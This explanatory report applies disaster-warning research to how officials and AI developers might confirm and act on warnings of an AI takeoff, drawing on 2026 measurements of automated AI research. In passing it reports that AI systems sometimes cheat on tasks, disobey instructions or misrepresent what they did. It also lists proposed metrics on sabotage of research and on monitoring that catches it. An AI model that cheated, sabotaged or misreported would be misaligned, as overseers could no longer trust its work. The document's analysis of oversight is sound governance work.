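# Confirming and acting on warnings of AI takeoff: what disaster-warning research implies for officials and developers

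## What a takeoff warning would be about, and what signs exist

An AI takeoff, or intelligence explosion, is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. None has happened so far. A takeoff warning is a message that a takeoff may be starting or near. An AI developer might send one to a government, or an outside evaluator might publish one. Nobody has data on how people respond to a confirmed warning of this kind, but disaster researchers have studied for decades how people respond to warnings of floods, hurricanes and other hazards. They find that people usually check a warning with others before acting on it, which takes time.

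A flood can illustrate the terms disaster researchers use. Suppose a family living beside a river sees brown water covering the lower field and the neighbours loading a car. Each of these sights is a cue, meaning evidence that people notice directly, either from the hazard or from what others do. Then the county texts residents to leave, which is a warning because it comes from another party. Before packing, the parents ring a cousin upstream and check the river gauge. Researchers call this talking and searching "milling". Driving to higher ground is the protective action, a step that reduces harm from the threat. The lead time runs from the text message until water cuts the road and the family can no longer drive out. If the message arrives at two o'clock and the road floods at five, the family has three hours, and milling uses up part of them.

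With AI, the cue might be a measurement inside a company, and the protective action might be to pause a training run. Nobody knows how long the lead time would be.

### How AI research could speed itself up

AI developers use their existing AI systems for part of the research and engineering that produces the next ones. AI research becomes self-accelerating when the systems do enough of this work that each improvement speeds up the next. Chan, Winter and colleagues explain the mechanism in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). AI systems get better and faster at research, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. This larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

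The possible size of that workforce explains much of the concern. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, while leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems reach the level of expert researchers and cost no more to run than they do today, so it describes the workforce a takeoff could use, not one that exists now.

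The loop could involve better chips as well as better software. But chip factories take years to build, while a developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately, so most of the analysis concerns software.

A related idea is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and develop their own successors. In its full form, they do this without humans driving the steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that the company has not reached full recursive self-improvement and that it is not inevitable. Research can become self-accelerating well before then, while people still choose the problems and judge the results.

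### What could slow the loop down

Chan and colleagues list four frictions. The first is diminishing returns, since the easy discoveries come early and later ones take more work. The second is a shortage of computing power for experiments or of data for training. The third is that some tasks may resist automation. The fourth is that some steps take a long time no matter who does them, such as a large training run, which can last three months or more.

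Even a few tasks that AI can't automate can limit how much it speeds up the work. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go only ten times faster. If people kept a third of the work, it would go at most three times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. Once its engineers were submitting far more code, human review became the bottleneck.

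For diminishing returns there is a number to estimate, the returns to research effort, which economists write as r. Chan and colleagues start from a standard equation for the growth of software quality, A, over time:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much additional labour adds to progress, and is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. Once AI systems do all of the research, E rises in proportion to A, because better software supplies more research labour. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it increases over time if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. If r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls even with all research automated, because diminishing returns outweigh the added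 labour.

With r at about 1.4, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour but needs only about 1.65 times as much to keep improving at the same rate, so progress speeds up. With r at 0.73, it needs about 2.6 times as much labour but still supplies only twice as much, so progress slows.

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research to produce central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that software quality doubles in the first four and a half months and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

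The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so r could plausibly be below 1 in the first two. The central estimates may also be too high or too low. They come from years in which computing power grew very fast, and some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the extra computing power, in which case the true r is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including these would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by the number of people publishing papers in a field, a rough proxy that could err in either direction. Economists have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year. Eventually r must fall below 1, because computation has physical limits.

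There is less evidence on the other frictions. Software alone might produce a takeoff if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but the limited data suggest it could not if useful experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues consider this question open. They also judge that the gains from automation are still too small to set off a takeoff, although newer systems are probably getting close.

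### Who sees the evidence

Four groups are involved in a takeoff warning. Developers see the evidence first, because they use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Outside evaluators, such as the research groups METR and Epoch AI, test released models and sometimes work inside a company with its permission. Officials can require reports and order or negotiate protective action, but they depend on developers and evaluators for most of what they know. The public sees the products and whatever the other groups publish.

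Existing reporting laws do little to change that order. According to Chan and colleagues, current rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. As a result, most of the public figures are ones that companies chose to release.

### The signs that developers published in 2026

Commentators often repeat three figures from Anthropic's June report. In May 2026 Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The 80% figure covers lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and the company considers it conservative. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

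The second figure is output per engineer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. In a July 2026 note from METR (2026), one researcher lists reasons why the overstatement could be large. For instance, AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job, and much of the additional code may be low-stakes work that nobody would have written before.

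The third figure comes from a March 2026 poll in which Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the real effect was somewhat lower, partly because other studies have found that software developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic also tested research judgement. It deliberately selected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice about what to do next, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. On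 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' choice was judged better only about 20% of the time.

In September Anthropic added a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI takes no part in a task, to level 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 4 the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. By August about 26% of the research and development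 work had reached level 4, up from less than 1% in February, and none had reached level 5.

That change was strikingly fast, and this figure comes closest to the definition of self-accelerating research. But Claude did the rating, and a share of the work is not the same as a share of the progress, because the remaining 74% may include the decisions on which everything else depends.

OpenAI's figures measure the running time of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, writing and running code as they go. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total running time had been less than humans' total working time. OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the hours agents run and dividing by eight.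 eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, spread over many agents at once and including agents that other agents started. The ratio does not mean that agents did three days' worth of a researcher's work.

OpenAI also reported that success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But among the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a great deal over the period, which makes it hard to say how much of the increase came from the agents.

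### What researchers have proposed to measure

None of these figures follows a common standard. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen metrics that companies, governments and outside groups could track. The metrics are meant to show how far automation has gone, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the work. The paper appeared in March 2026, before the companies released most of their figures. Chan, Padarath and their colleagues work mainly at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, and at the University of Oxford.

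| Type of metric | What it would track |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; the same tasks done by people, by AI and by mixed teams; how often oversight systems catch an AI instructed to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | Staff views on how they use AI and how much it helps; how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as which models to train |
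| Operations | How researchers spend their time; the share of AI-produced work that has defects; incidents in which AI systems try to subvert real research |
| Organisation | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how a company divides its computing power; computing as a share of research spending; which actions AI systems may take without human approval |

Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is enough and that combinations are more informative. For example, if companies gave AI a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-produced work were rising, that would be more worrying than either change alone. Anthropic's staff poll corresponds to one of the survey metrics, and the company's September release also covered how it divides its computing power. Officials would learn more about control from the metrics on defects and high-stakes decisions,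 but these take more effort to collect or involve information that companies consider sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments for several of these metrics, possibly as industry-wide totals. Outsiders could start tracking two of the fourteen metrics, researcher headcount and the use of computing power, from public sources.

### Evidence against rapid automation

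Other evidence from 2026 is less dramatic. Anthropic states in its June report that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals, in both engineering and research. People are still better at deciding which problems matter and at recognising a dead end.

High benchmark scores do not show that this gap is closing. Chan and colleagues point out in their March paper that real research involves vaguer goals, longer projects and messier feedback than benchmarks contain, so rising scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. Test material can also leak into training data, which makes models look more capable than they are.

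In their September paper, Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

There have also been successes. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, namely how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, while the agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which gave the agents a clear score to aim at that many research questions lack. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

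The disagreement is about how much AI progress depends on judgement and new ideas. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If that is right, research could accelerate a good deal while people still choose its direction. If judgement and new ideas matter more, the work people still do will limit the pace, as in Amdahl's law. Claude's weakness in choosing goals is therefore stronger evidence against full recursive self-improvement in the near future than against self-accelerating research with people still in charge.

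### Why activity is not progress

A takeoff is a change in research output, but lines of code, agent hours and staff estimates all describe inputs. Estimates of how much more productive researchers must become for overall progress to double differ enormously. METR's July note offers a guess of about 3.5 times. Anthropic has estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the speed-up it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes that to mean a factor of about 40, and its own guess is about 5. If Anthropic's staff were right that they had become four times as productive, the company's progress would have roughly doubled by the METR note's estimate but barely changed by Anthropic's.

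Measuring the output directly avoids this problem, but METR (2026) points out in a different July note that such measures always lag, because evaluators can observe an improvement only after a finished model has it. Evaluators must also separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and additional computing power. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies rarely publish it, but OpenAI released its record in November 2026, and Anthropic released its own on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss does not cover the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Benchmarks test those skills but are becoming too easy for the strongest models. *AI R&D-relevant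 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* by the news site Bot Mutiny (2026). The benchmark speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when the calculation included models from all developers.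 METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

A doubling with that much uncertainty is a serious sign, but it does not show whether the loop has r above 1. Progress at twice the old rate could be the start of continuing acceleration, or a one-time increase after developers adopted a new tool. Telling the two apart takes several measurements over time, and each one arrives late.

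Outsiders also cannot check the reading themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, and METR noted that even the people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had already said that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It concluded that it may be difficult either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

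## The questions between receiving a warning and acting on it

Before the family by the river can drive away, they have to decide whether the flood is real, whether it will reach their house, where they could go and whether they need to leave at once. Disaster researchers have worked out the usual order of such questions by studying what people did after real warnings. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) revises one detailed account, known as the PADM, to fit newer evidence. The model describes how people typically decide, but few people take every step in exactly this order, and a credible or powerful enough source may get people to leave at once without explaining anything.

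### What people notice and what they make of it

The process can start with an environmental cue from the hazard (the brown water), a social cue from other people's behaviour (the neighbours loading their car) or a warning (the county's text).

Hazards differ in the cues they provide. Few people would mistake a tornado's funnel cloud and roar for anything else. The sea may draw back before a tsunami, but people on the beach can easily misread this. Ionising radiation gives no cue, so people depend on instruments and on whoever reads them. For almost everyone outside the developers, an AI takeoff would probably resemble radiation in this respect.

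A person then has to receive the information (exposure), heed it (attention) and understand it (comprehension). These processes are largely automatic, and a warning can fail at any of them. Tornado warnings on an English-language radio station never reached the people of Saragosa, Texas, who listened to Spanish-language stations. Many people don't understand specialist words such as "millirem", and a minister might not understand "returns to research effort".

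The information people take in shapes three core perceptions: their views of the threat, the possible protective actions and the other parties involved (the "stakeholders").

Disaster researchers define perceived threat mainly by the personal consequences people expect, such as injury, damage to their home or disruption to work and school. How often people think about the hazard in daily life also matters. People who think and talk about earthquakes more often are more likely to prepare for them.

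People judge a protective action by how well it works, whether it has other uses, and how much money, time, skill, effort and cooperation it requires. In studies of long-term precautions, what people do is clearly related to effectiveness but only weakly related to cost and effort. Most of those precautions were inexpensive, though, and Lindell and Perry do not know whether that explains the weak relationship. It would be risky to assume that cost matters as little when the action is to pause a training run.

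People's views of stakeholders include how much they think each one knows, how far they trust it and who they think is responsible for providing protection. Beliefs about responsibility can directly affect whether people act. Early earthquake research attributed low rates of preparation to residents' belief that protecting them was mainly the federal government's job.

### Five decisions and three searches

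With these perceptions in mind, people work through the questions in five decision stages. If they cannot answer one with a clear yes or no, they look for information in three further stages.

| Stage | Question | The family by the river |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is there a real threat that I should attend to? | Is the river really flooding? |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | Will the water reach our house? |
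| Protective action search | What could I do? | We could drive to higher ground or move upstairs. |
| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | Driving is safer while the road is open. |
| Protective action implementation | Do I need to act now? | The road floods at five, so we must leave by four. |
| Information needs assessment | What do I need to know? | How fast is the water rising? |
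| Communication action assessment | Where and how can I find out? | The river gauge, or our cousin upstream. |
| Communication action implementation | Do I need to know now? | Yes, so we ring her at once. |

The first question is hard because people routinely try to go on seeing their surroundings as normal despite evidence to the contrary. Across floods, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents, researchers have found that people who believe more firmly in the threat are more likely to respond. At the fourth stage, carrying on as usual is nearly always one of the options. That stage produces a plan, which may be detailed or little more than a vague goal. A specific evacuation plan needs at least a destination, a route and a means of transport. At the fifth stage, people often hold back because acting takes resources they would rather use for something else.

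People who decide to act on a warning do not always do so. Some who want to leave lack a car, a safe route or somewhere to go, and families whose members are apart rarely leave until they have made contact. Lindell and Perry call such conditions impediments, and they call conditions that make action easier facilitators. Impediments seem to explain most cases in which people fail to do what they intended.

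The last part of the model is a feedback loop. What people learn from a phone call or a news report enters the model as a new warning or cue, and they may have to reconsider questions they had already answered. People also seek this information to check whether the original warning was true.

### How ambiguity can use up the time

If a warning leaves one of the questions open, the recipient has to look for the answer elsewhere. The search takes time and often turns up contradictory messages from several sources, which raise a new question, so the recipient searches again. Lindell and Perry warn that ambiguity can keep people in this loop until it is too late to complete a protective action.

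The family has three hours before the road floods. If packing and driving take one hour, they have two hours for questions. If each call takes half an hour to produce an answer, they have time for four calls, and a fifth would leave them too little time to get out.

The evidence supports parts of this argument. Earlier studies link ambiguous warnings to longer searching, and hurricane research shows that many people wait until the last minute to leave and don't allow for bad weather or heavy traffic. The endless loop is therefore a plausible danger, but Lindell and Perry give no figure for how often people search until it is too late. As of 2012, they also knew of no research on how long people take to prepare mentally, as opposed to packing and collecting the children.

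How people search for information also depends on how much time they think they have. When a disaster is imminent, they may contact many people over minutes to hours. Without a deadline, they tend to follow the news passively. For example, residents told that there is a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years may keep watching passively until it happens. A takeoff warning would probably lack a deadline too, because nobody knows the lead time, so passive watching may be a greater danger among its recipients than frantic searching.

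### A shorter sequence

In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, Mileti and Sorensen (1990) reviewed more than 200 studies and described the process more simply. People hear a warning, understand it, believe it, personalise it (conclude that it applies to them), decide what to do, and try to do it. They look for confirmation at every stage. Like Lindell and Perry, Mileti and Sorensen allow that some people skip stages or take them in a different order.

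The two accounts largely agree. Believing corresponds to risk identification in PADM, and personalising to risk assessment. PADM splits the decision about what to do into three questions and the search for confirmation into another three, so it is better for identifying which piece of information a person lacks. Mileti and Sorensen say more about understanding, by which they mean the personal meaning people attach to a message, not whether they interpret it correctly. The same flood warning can lead one person to imagine a wall of water and another to imagine water up to the ankles. Some people take a 50% probability as certain and others as unlikely. A report that AI progress has doubled would be at least as open to different interpretations.

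Later reviews kept this sequence. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) applied it to nuclear power plants and argued that the same principles explain how people respond to warnings, whether the hazard is a flood, an explosion or a toxic chemical. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) treats the steps from understanding to confirming as part of milling, and finds that milling happens regardless of the hazard, technology or source.

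### Whether findings about households apply to officials and companies

PADM covers many hazards, but most of the evidence concerns members of the public deciding how to protect themselves and their families. Lindell and Perry list three main uses for it: planning risk communication, modelling evacuations and explaining long-term precautions such as bolting a house to its foundations. AI is not among them, and the closest they come is to suggest that interviews about people's beliefs would be useful for studying new technologies such as nanotechnology. Applying PADM to a takeoff warning is therefore an inference that would need testing.

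The model is also incomplete for households. Lindell and Perry write that what motivates people to take protective action is still not entirely clear, and they do not know whether the three core perceptions explain enough of the differences between people. Some people may have no detailed beliefs about a hazard, only a general sense of concern, and many officials may be in that position with AI.

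One test of the model, *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* (Heath, Lee and colleagues, 2018), used telephone surveys of people living near petrochemical plants, with 400 respondents in each of four years between 1995 and 2012. People's views of the protective action and of what other parties expected predicted whether they intended to shelter indoors during a chemical release, but how threatening they found the hazard did not. The surveys measured intentions, not behaviour. The residents also had a familiar hazard and one well-publicised action to take. A takeoff offers neither, so it is harder to say whether the size of the threat would have as little effect on officials. Still, the result suggests that a warning which only describes the danger may leave out what people need most.

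Officials and companies also differ from households in ways that household surveys can't capture. They act on behalf of others, answer to superiors or shareholders, and usually need other organisations to cooperate. Emergency planning for nuclear plants is the closest parallel to AI. Mileti and Peek describe how the plant's staff detect a problem, judge whether it threatens the public and notify an official. The official decides whom else to involve, and emergency managers then decide whether to warn the public and what to recommend. At each step, an organisation has to interpret a message before passing it on.

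Such chains have often gone wrong. Sorensen and Mileti's *Decision-making uncertainties in emergency warning system organizations* (1987) reviewed 39 historical accounts of warning organisations and identified 19 kinds of uncertainty in four classes: interpreting the event, communicating about it, judging the effects of issuing a warning, and outside influences. The main problems were recognising the hazard and physically getting the message to the next organisation. Physically passing on a takeoff warning would seldom be a problem, but recognising the hazard would be at least as hard as in those cases.

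In their 1990 review, the same researchers described failures that are easy to imagine in AI. The mining company responsible for the reservoir at Buffalo Creek, in West Virginia, did not see raising the alarm as part of its role, so it gave officials no timely alert when the dam failed. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Taft, Louisiana, company staff did not explain the accident in terms that local officials could use. At Mount St. Helens, emergency organisations received raw data on earthquakes and plumes, and they neglected other duties, including warning the public, while they tried to interpret it.

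The evidence on warning organisations is thinner than the evidence on households. Mileti and Sorensen counted about 200 publications on how the public responds to warnings, but only a few analytical case studies of warning organisations and three or four dozen anecdotal histories. Historians also tend to write about failures, so it is hard to say how often warning chains work well.

Research on warnings of war adds evidence about senior officials. In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) examined how the United States, Britain, Germany, the UN, the EU and the OSCE (a European security organisation) received warnings about four conflicts, from Rwanda in 1994 to Ukraine in 2014. The first chapter, *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, distinguishes three effects that a warning can have, which are to make policymakers pay more attention, change their attitudes or get them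 to act. These correspond roughly to attention, risk identification and implementation in PADM, which is some reason to think that PADM's broad order also applies to officials.

In their concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, Meyer and colleagues argue that earlier researchers counted too many warnings and overrated how persuasive they were. Most of the analyses that reached governments were not clearly presented as warnings, or were so heavily qualified that the warning was hard to find. Accounts of ignored warnings usually blame the recipients, but in PADM's terms, many of these messages may have failed at comprehension, before recipients could decide whether to believe them.

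Officials also receive warnings under different conditions than households do. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, points out that a specialist rarely encounters warnings, while senior officials get them from many sources, often with a request for money. Officials learn to ask what the sender stands to gain, and they compare a new threat with one they remember. Meyer suggests that European officials may have underestimated the coronavirus in 2020 partly because they had planned for influenza, and partly because many in Britain remembered being criticized for overreacting to the mild swine flu of 2009.

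*Inside-Up Warnings within States and International Organisations*, a chapter by Meyer and colleagues on warnings from inside governments, found that earlier policies, shared beliefs about a conflict and an organisation's culture also affected how persuasive a warning was. They deliberately chose governments and organisations that had committed to preventing conflict, so warnings may face larger obstacles elsewhere.

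This research suggests that PADM's questions apply to officials and companies, but that people in organisations must also settle whether the decision is theirs to make and who else has to agree. PADM touches on both questions by covering beliefs about responsibility and the cooperation an action requires, but it gives neither its own stage. For an official, either question could take longer to settle than all the others combined.

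### How a company's safety lead might respond

Suppose an AI developer tests its models on a fixed set of research tasks and finds that they improved twice as fast from July to September as from April to June. The company's safety lead reads this in an internal report. The next day, the company writes to a government official responsible for AI risks. Both people's responses are guesses based on the research above.

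The safety lead can see the evidence directly, so she has a cue. She reads such reports regularly and knows what the tests measure, so she has little trouble with exposure or comprehension. She might have trouble with attention if every report for the past year has included a record result.

*Is the threat real?* She would want to see the same doubling on other tests, and to know how much of it came from AI systems doing research and how much from extra computing power or staff. Her team could work on both. She would also want the next quarter's figure, which does not exist yet, to see whether the doubling was a one-time jump. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and its estimate was still very uncertain.

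*Does the company need to protect itself and others?* Faster progress is dangerous mainly if people are losing control of the work. It would help her judge this to have records of how many defects reviewers miss and which decisions the company has handed to AI systems, but she has no agreed threshold for acting on them.

*What could the company do?* She can probably list several options from memory. The company could pause the next training run, stop using the newest model for research, add more human review or ask the government for help.

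*Which option is best?* She can estimate what each would cost. The benefit of a pause is harder to judge because it depends partly on whether competitors would continue, and she cannot see their measurements.

*Does the company need to act now?* She is most likely to stall at this question. She may have no authority to stop a training run, and the executives who do will probably ask whether the doubling will last. To answer them, she has to go through the three information stages. She knows she needs the next reading and the competitors' figures. Her own team can supply the reading, but the figures would have to come from companies that have reasons to keep them secret. Whether she needs the answers now depends on the lead time, which is unknown.

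Delay reduces the time left to act, even if nobody decides to wait. Two more quarterly readings would take six months, about a third of the time that a tenfold acceleration takes after full automation in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

Even if the executives agree to act, she may not have enough reviewers to add human review, which was already the bottleneck at Anthropic. Any step she takes also affects the process being measured. If the company stopped using its newest model, the next reading might fall, and her colleagues could take that as evidence that there had been no threat.

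### How an official might respond to the same measurement

The official has a warning but almost no cues of his own. He hears about the doubling only because the company chose to write to him. The letter competes with other warnings for his attention, and he may misread "doubled" as saying that the company's models are now twice as capable, when the company means that they are improving twice as fast.

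*Is the threat real?* He is likely to stall first on this question. The best answer would come from an independent evaluation by people with access to the company's data, but he may have no power to demand one, and a voluntary evaluation could take months. Meanwhile, he will probably wonder whether the company wrote because it is worried or because it wants to impress investors or shape regulation.

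*Does the official need to protect anyone?* A flood map shows which streets will be under water, but no comparable map exists for an AI takeoff, so the official cannot say who would be harmed, how badly or when. He would need a short account of what another year of AI progress, at the current rate or a rising one, could mean for the things he is responsible for, such as the security of the power grid.

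*What could he do?* That would depend on his legal powers and any plans his department has already made. Without such plans, he has to invent options during the emergency. He could ask the company for more data, question other developers, brief a minister or try to negotiate a pause.

*Which option is best?* Asking for data costs little and needs few people's approval, while a pause could cost a great deal and might involve several departments and perhaps other governments. The official therefore has a strong reason to ask for data, whether or not doing so would protect anyone.

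*Does he need to act now?* He is likely to stall again at this question because the letter gives no deadline. An official who acts on a false alarm has to explain the cost, but few people will notice if he waits another month.

At each stage the official can look for more information, and he can easily list what he needs to know, but he has few places to find it. The most obvious source is the company, and other departments or journalists may only repeat what the company told them. If he does not think he needs the answer urgently, he will put the matter on the agenda for the next quarterly meeting, which would be the passive watching that Lindell and Perry describe for hazards without a deadline. Even if he decides to seek a pause, he may face obstacles, such as a lack of legal authority or of staff who can check that the company has stopped.

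The safety lead and the official could also delay each other. Mileti and Sorensen found that decisions can come late, or not at all, when everyone thinks someone else is responsible for taking charge. Once the company has told the government, the safety lead may expect the government to step in if the matter is serious. The official may assume that a truly alarmed company would already have paused its work. Each would then take the other's inaction as a social cue that there was no need to hurry.

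## Judging who is giving the warning

The official in the last example could not check the company's measurement himself, so whether he believed the threat was real depended largely on what he thought of the company. Disaster researchers define source credibility as the degree to which recipients think a source knows the facts and reports them truthfully.

### What makes a source credible

Lindell and Perry connect the three qualities that people judge in a stakeholder (expertise, trustworthiness and responsibility for protection) to an older theory by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven. The theory distinguishes six kinds of power that one party can have over another's decisions. Two are the power to reward and the power to punish. Expert power comes from understanding causes and effects, as a hydrologist understands how rain upstream causes a flood. Information power comes from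 knowing current conditions, such as the level on the river gauge. Referent power comes from a shared identity, and legitimate power comes from the rights and duties of a role, such as county sheriff.

Expert and information power correspond to expertise, referent power to trustworthiness, and legitimate power to responsibility for protection. Trustworthiness covers fairness, lack of bias, accuracy and willingness to tell the whole story. Rewards and punishments work only while someone monitors compliance, which is rarely practical, so authorities mostly have to rely on being believed.

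With AI, expert power and information power often belong to different people. A professor may understand very well how training works without having seen any company's latest results, while an engineer who has seen them may not know what they imply for the pace of progress.

In the surveys that Lindell and Perry review, people rated stakeholders differently on all three qualities, and higher ratings were associated with stronger intentions to prepare for a hazard and with more actual preparation. A clear responsibility to warn may give a source more authority, but recipients who expect that source to protect them may do less to protect themselves, as the early earthquake research suggested.

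The survey findings are correlations, and they concern long-term precautions such as strapping a water heater to the wall. They do not show how many more families would leave a flooding valley if the sheriff, rather than a neighbour, told them to. They are even weaker evidence of how officials would treat a letter from an evaluator compared with one from a company.

People may also hear a warning both directly and from others who pass it on, and when the versions conflict, they spend longer looking for information. Takeoff warnings would probably conflict a good deal, because the possible sources know different things and have different reasons for speaking.

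### Five possible sources

The table applies the three qualities to the parties most likely to send a takeoff warning. The entries are inferences, since nobody has measured how officials rate these sources.

| Source | What it knows | Reasons for doubt | Responsibility for protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Its own measurements, before anyone else has them | Investors, customers and regulators all react to what it publishes | Controls the work that creates the risk |
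| Its employees | Their own part of the work, in detail | Many see only one team's results; they may be strongly committed to the company or in dispute with it | Little formal responsibility outside their jobs |
| An outside evaluator | Its own tests, plus whatever a company shares | Depends on companies for access and sometimes for permission to publish | Can inform people but cannot order anything |
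| A government institute | Its own tests, and possibly confidential data | Also depends on access; may face political pressure | The clearest public duty |
| Academics | How AI research works, and its history | Seldom see the newest systems or internal data | Can advise but cannot order anything |

None of the five is strong in every column. Even an outside evaluator needs the companies' help. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its past partners, and these companies have given it access to models and let it use them for free.

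A personal grievance is less likely to explain a warning when employees speak jointly, as some did in July 2026. But a warning from a hundred employees still rests on one measurement if they all got their information from the same internal report.

### Whether to believe a company

The first reason to believe a company's warning is its data, and the case is stronger when the company also invites restrictions on itself. When Anthropic published its figures in June 2026, it also called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this proposal as the most significant part of the publication. A company that only wanted to look powerful could have published the figures without the proposal.

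At least one outside analyst found the warning persuasive. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Anthropic was right to issue it and understated both the danger and the difficulty of controlling it. Goldstein works on technology and international security and has no obvious reason to favor the company. But his evidence about the pace of progress comes mostly from Anthropic's own publication, including the eightfold rise in code and the claim that the length of tasks its models can complete doubles about every four months. An official who read both would therefore get a second opinion but little independent evidence about the pace of progress.

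Anthropic would also give up less under the proposal than it may seem. Goldstein explains that, according to Anthropic, a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. The company therefore gives up nothing unless its rivals do too, and a joint pause could even protect whichever developer is ahead. A company that paused alone and explained why would give much stronger evidence that it believed its own warning.

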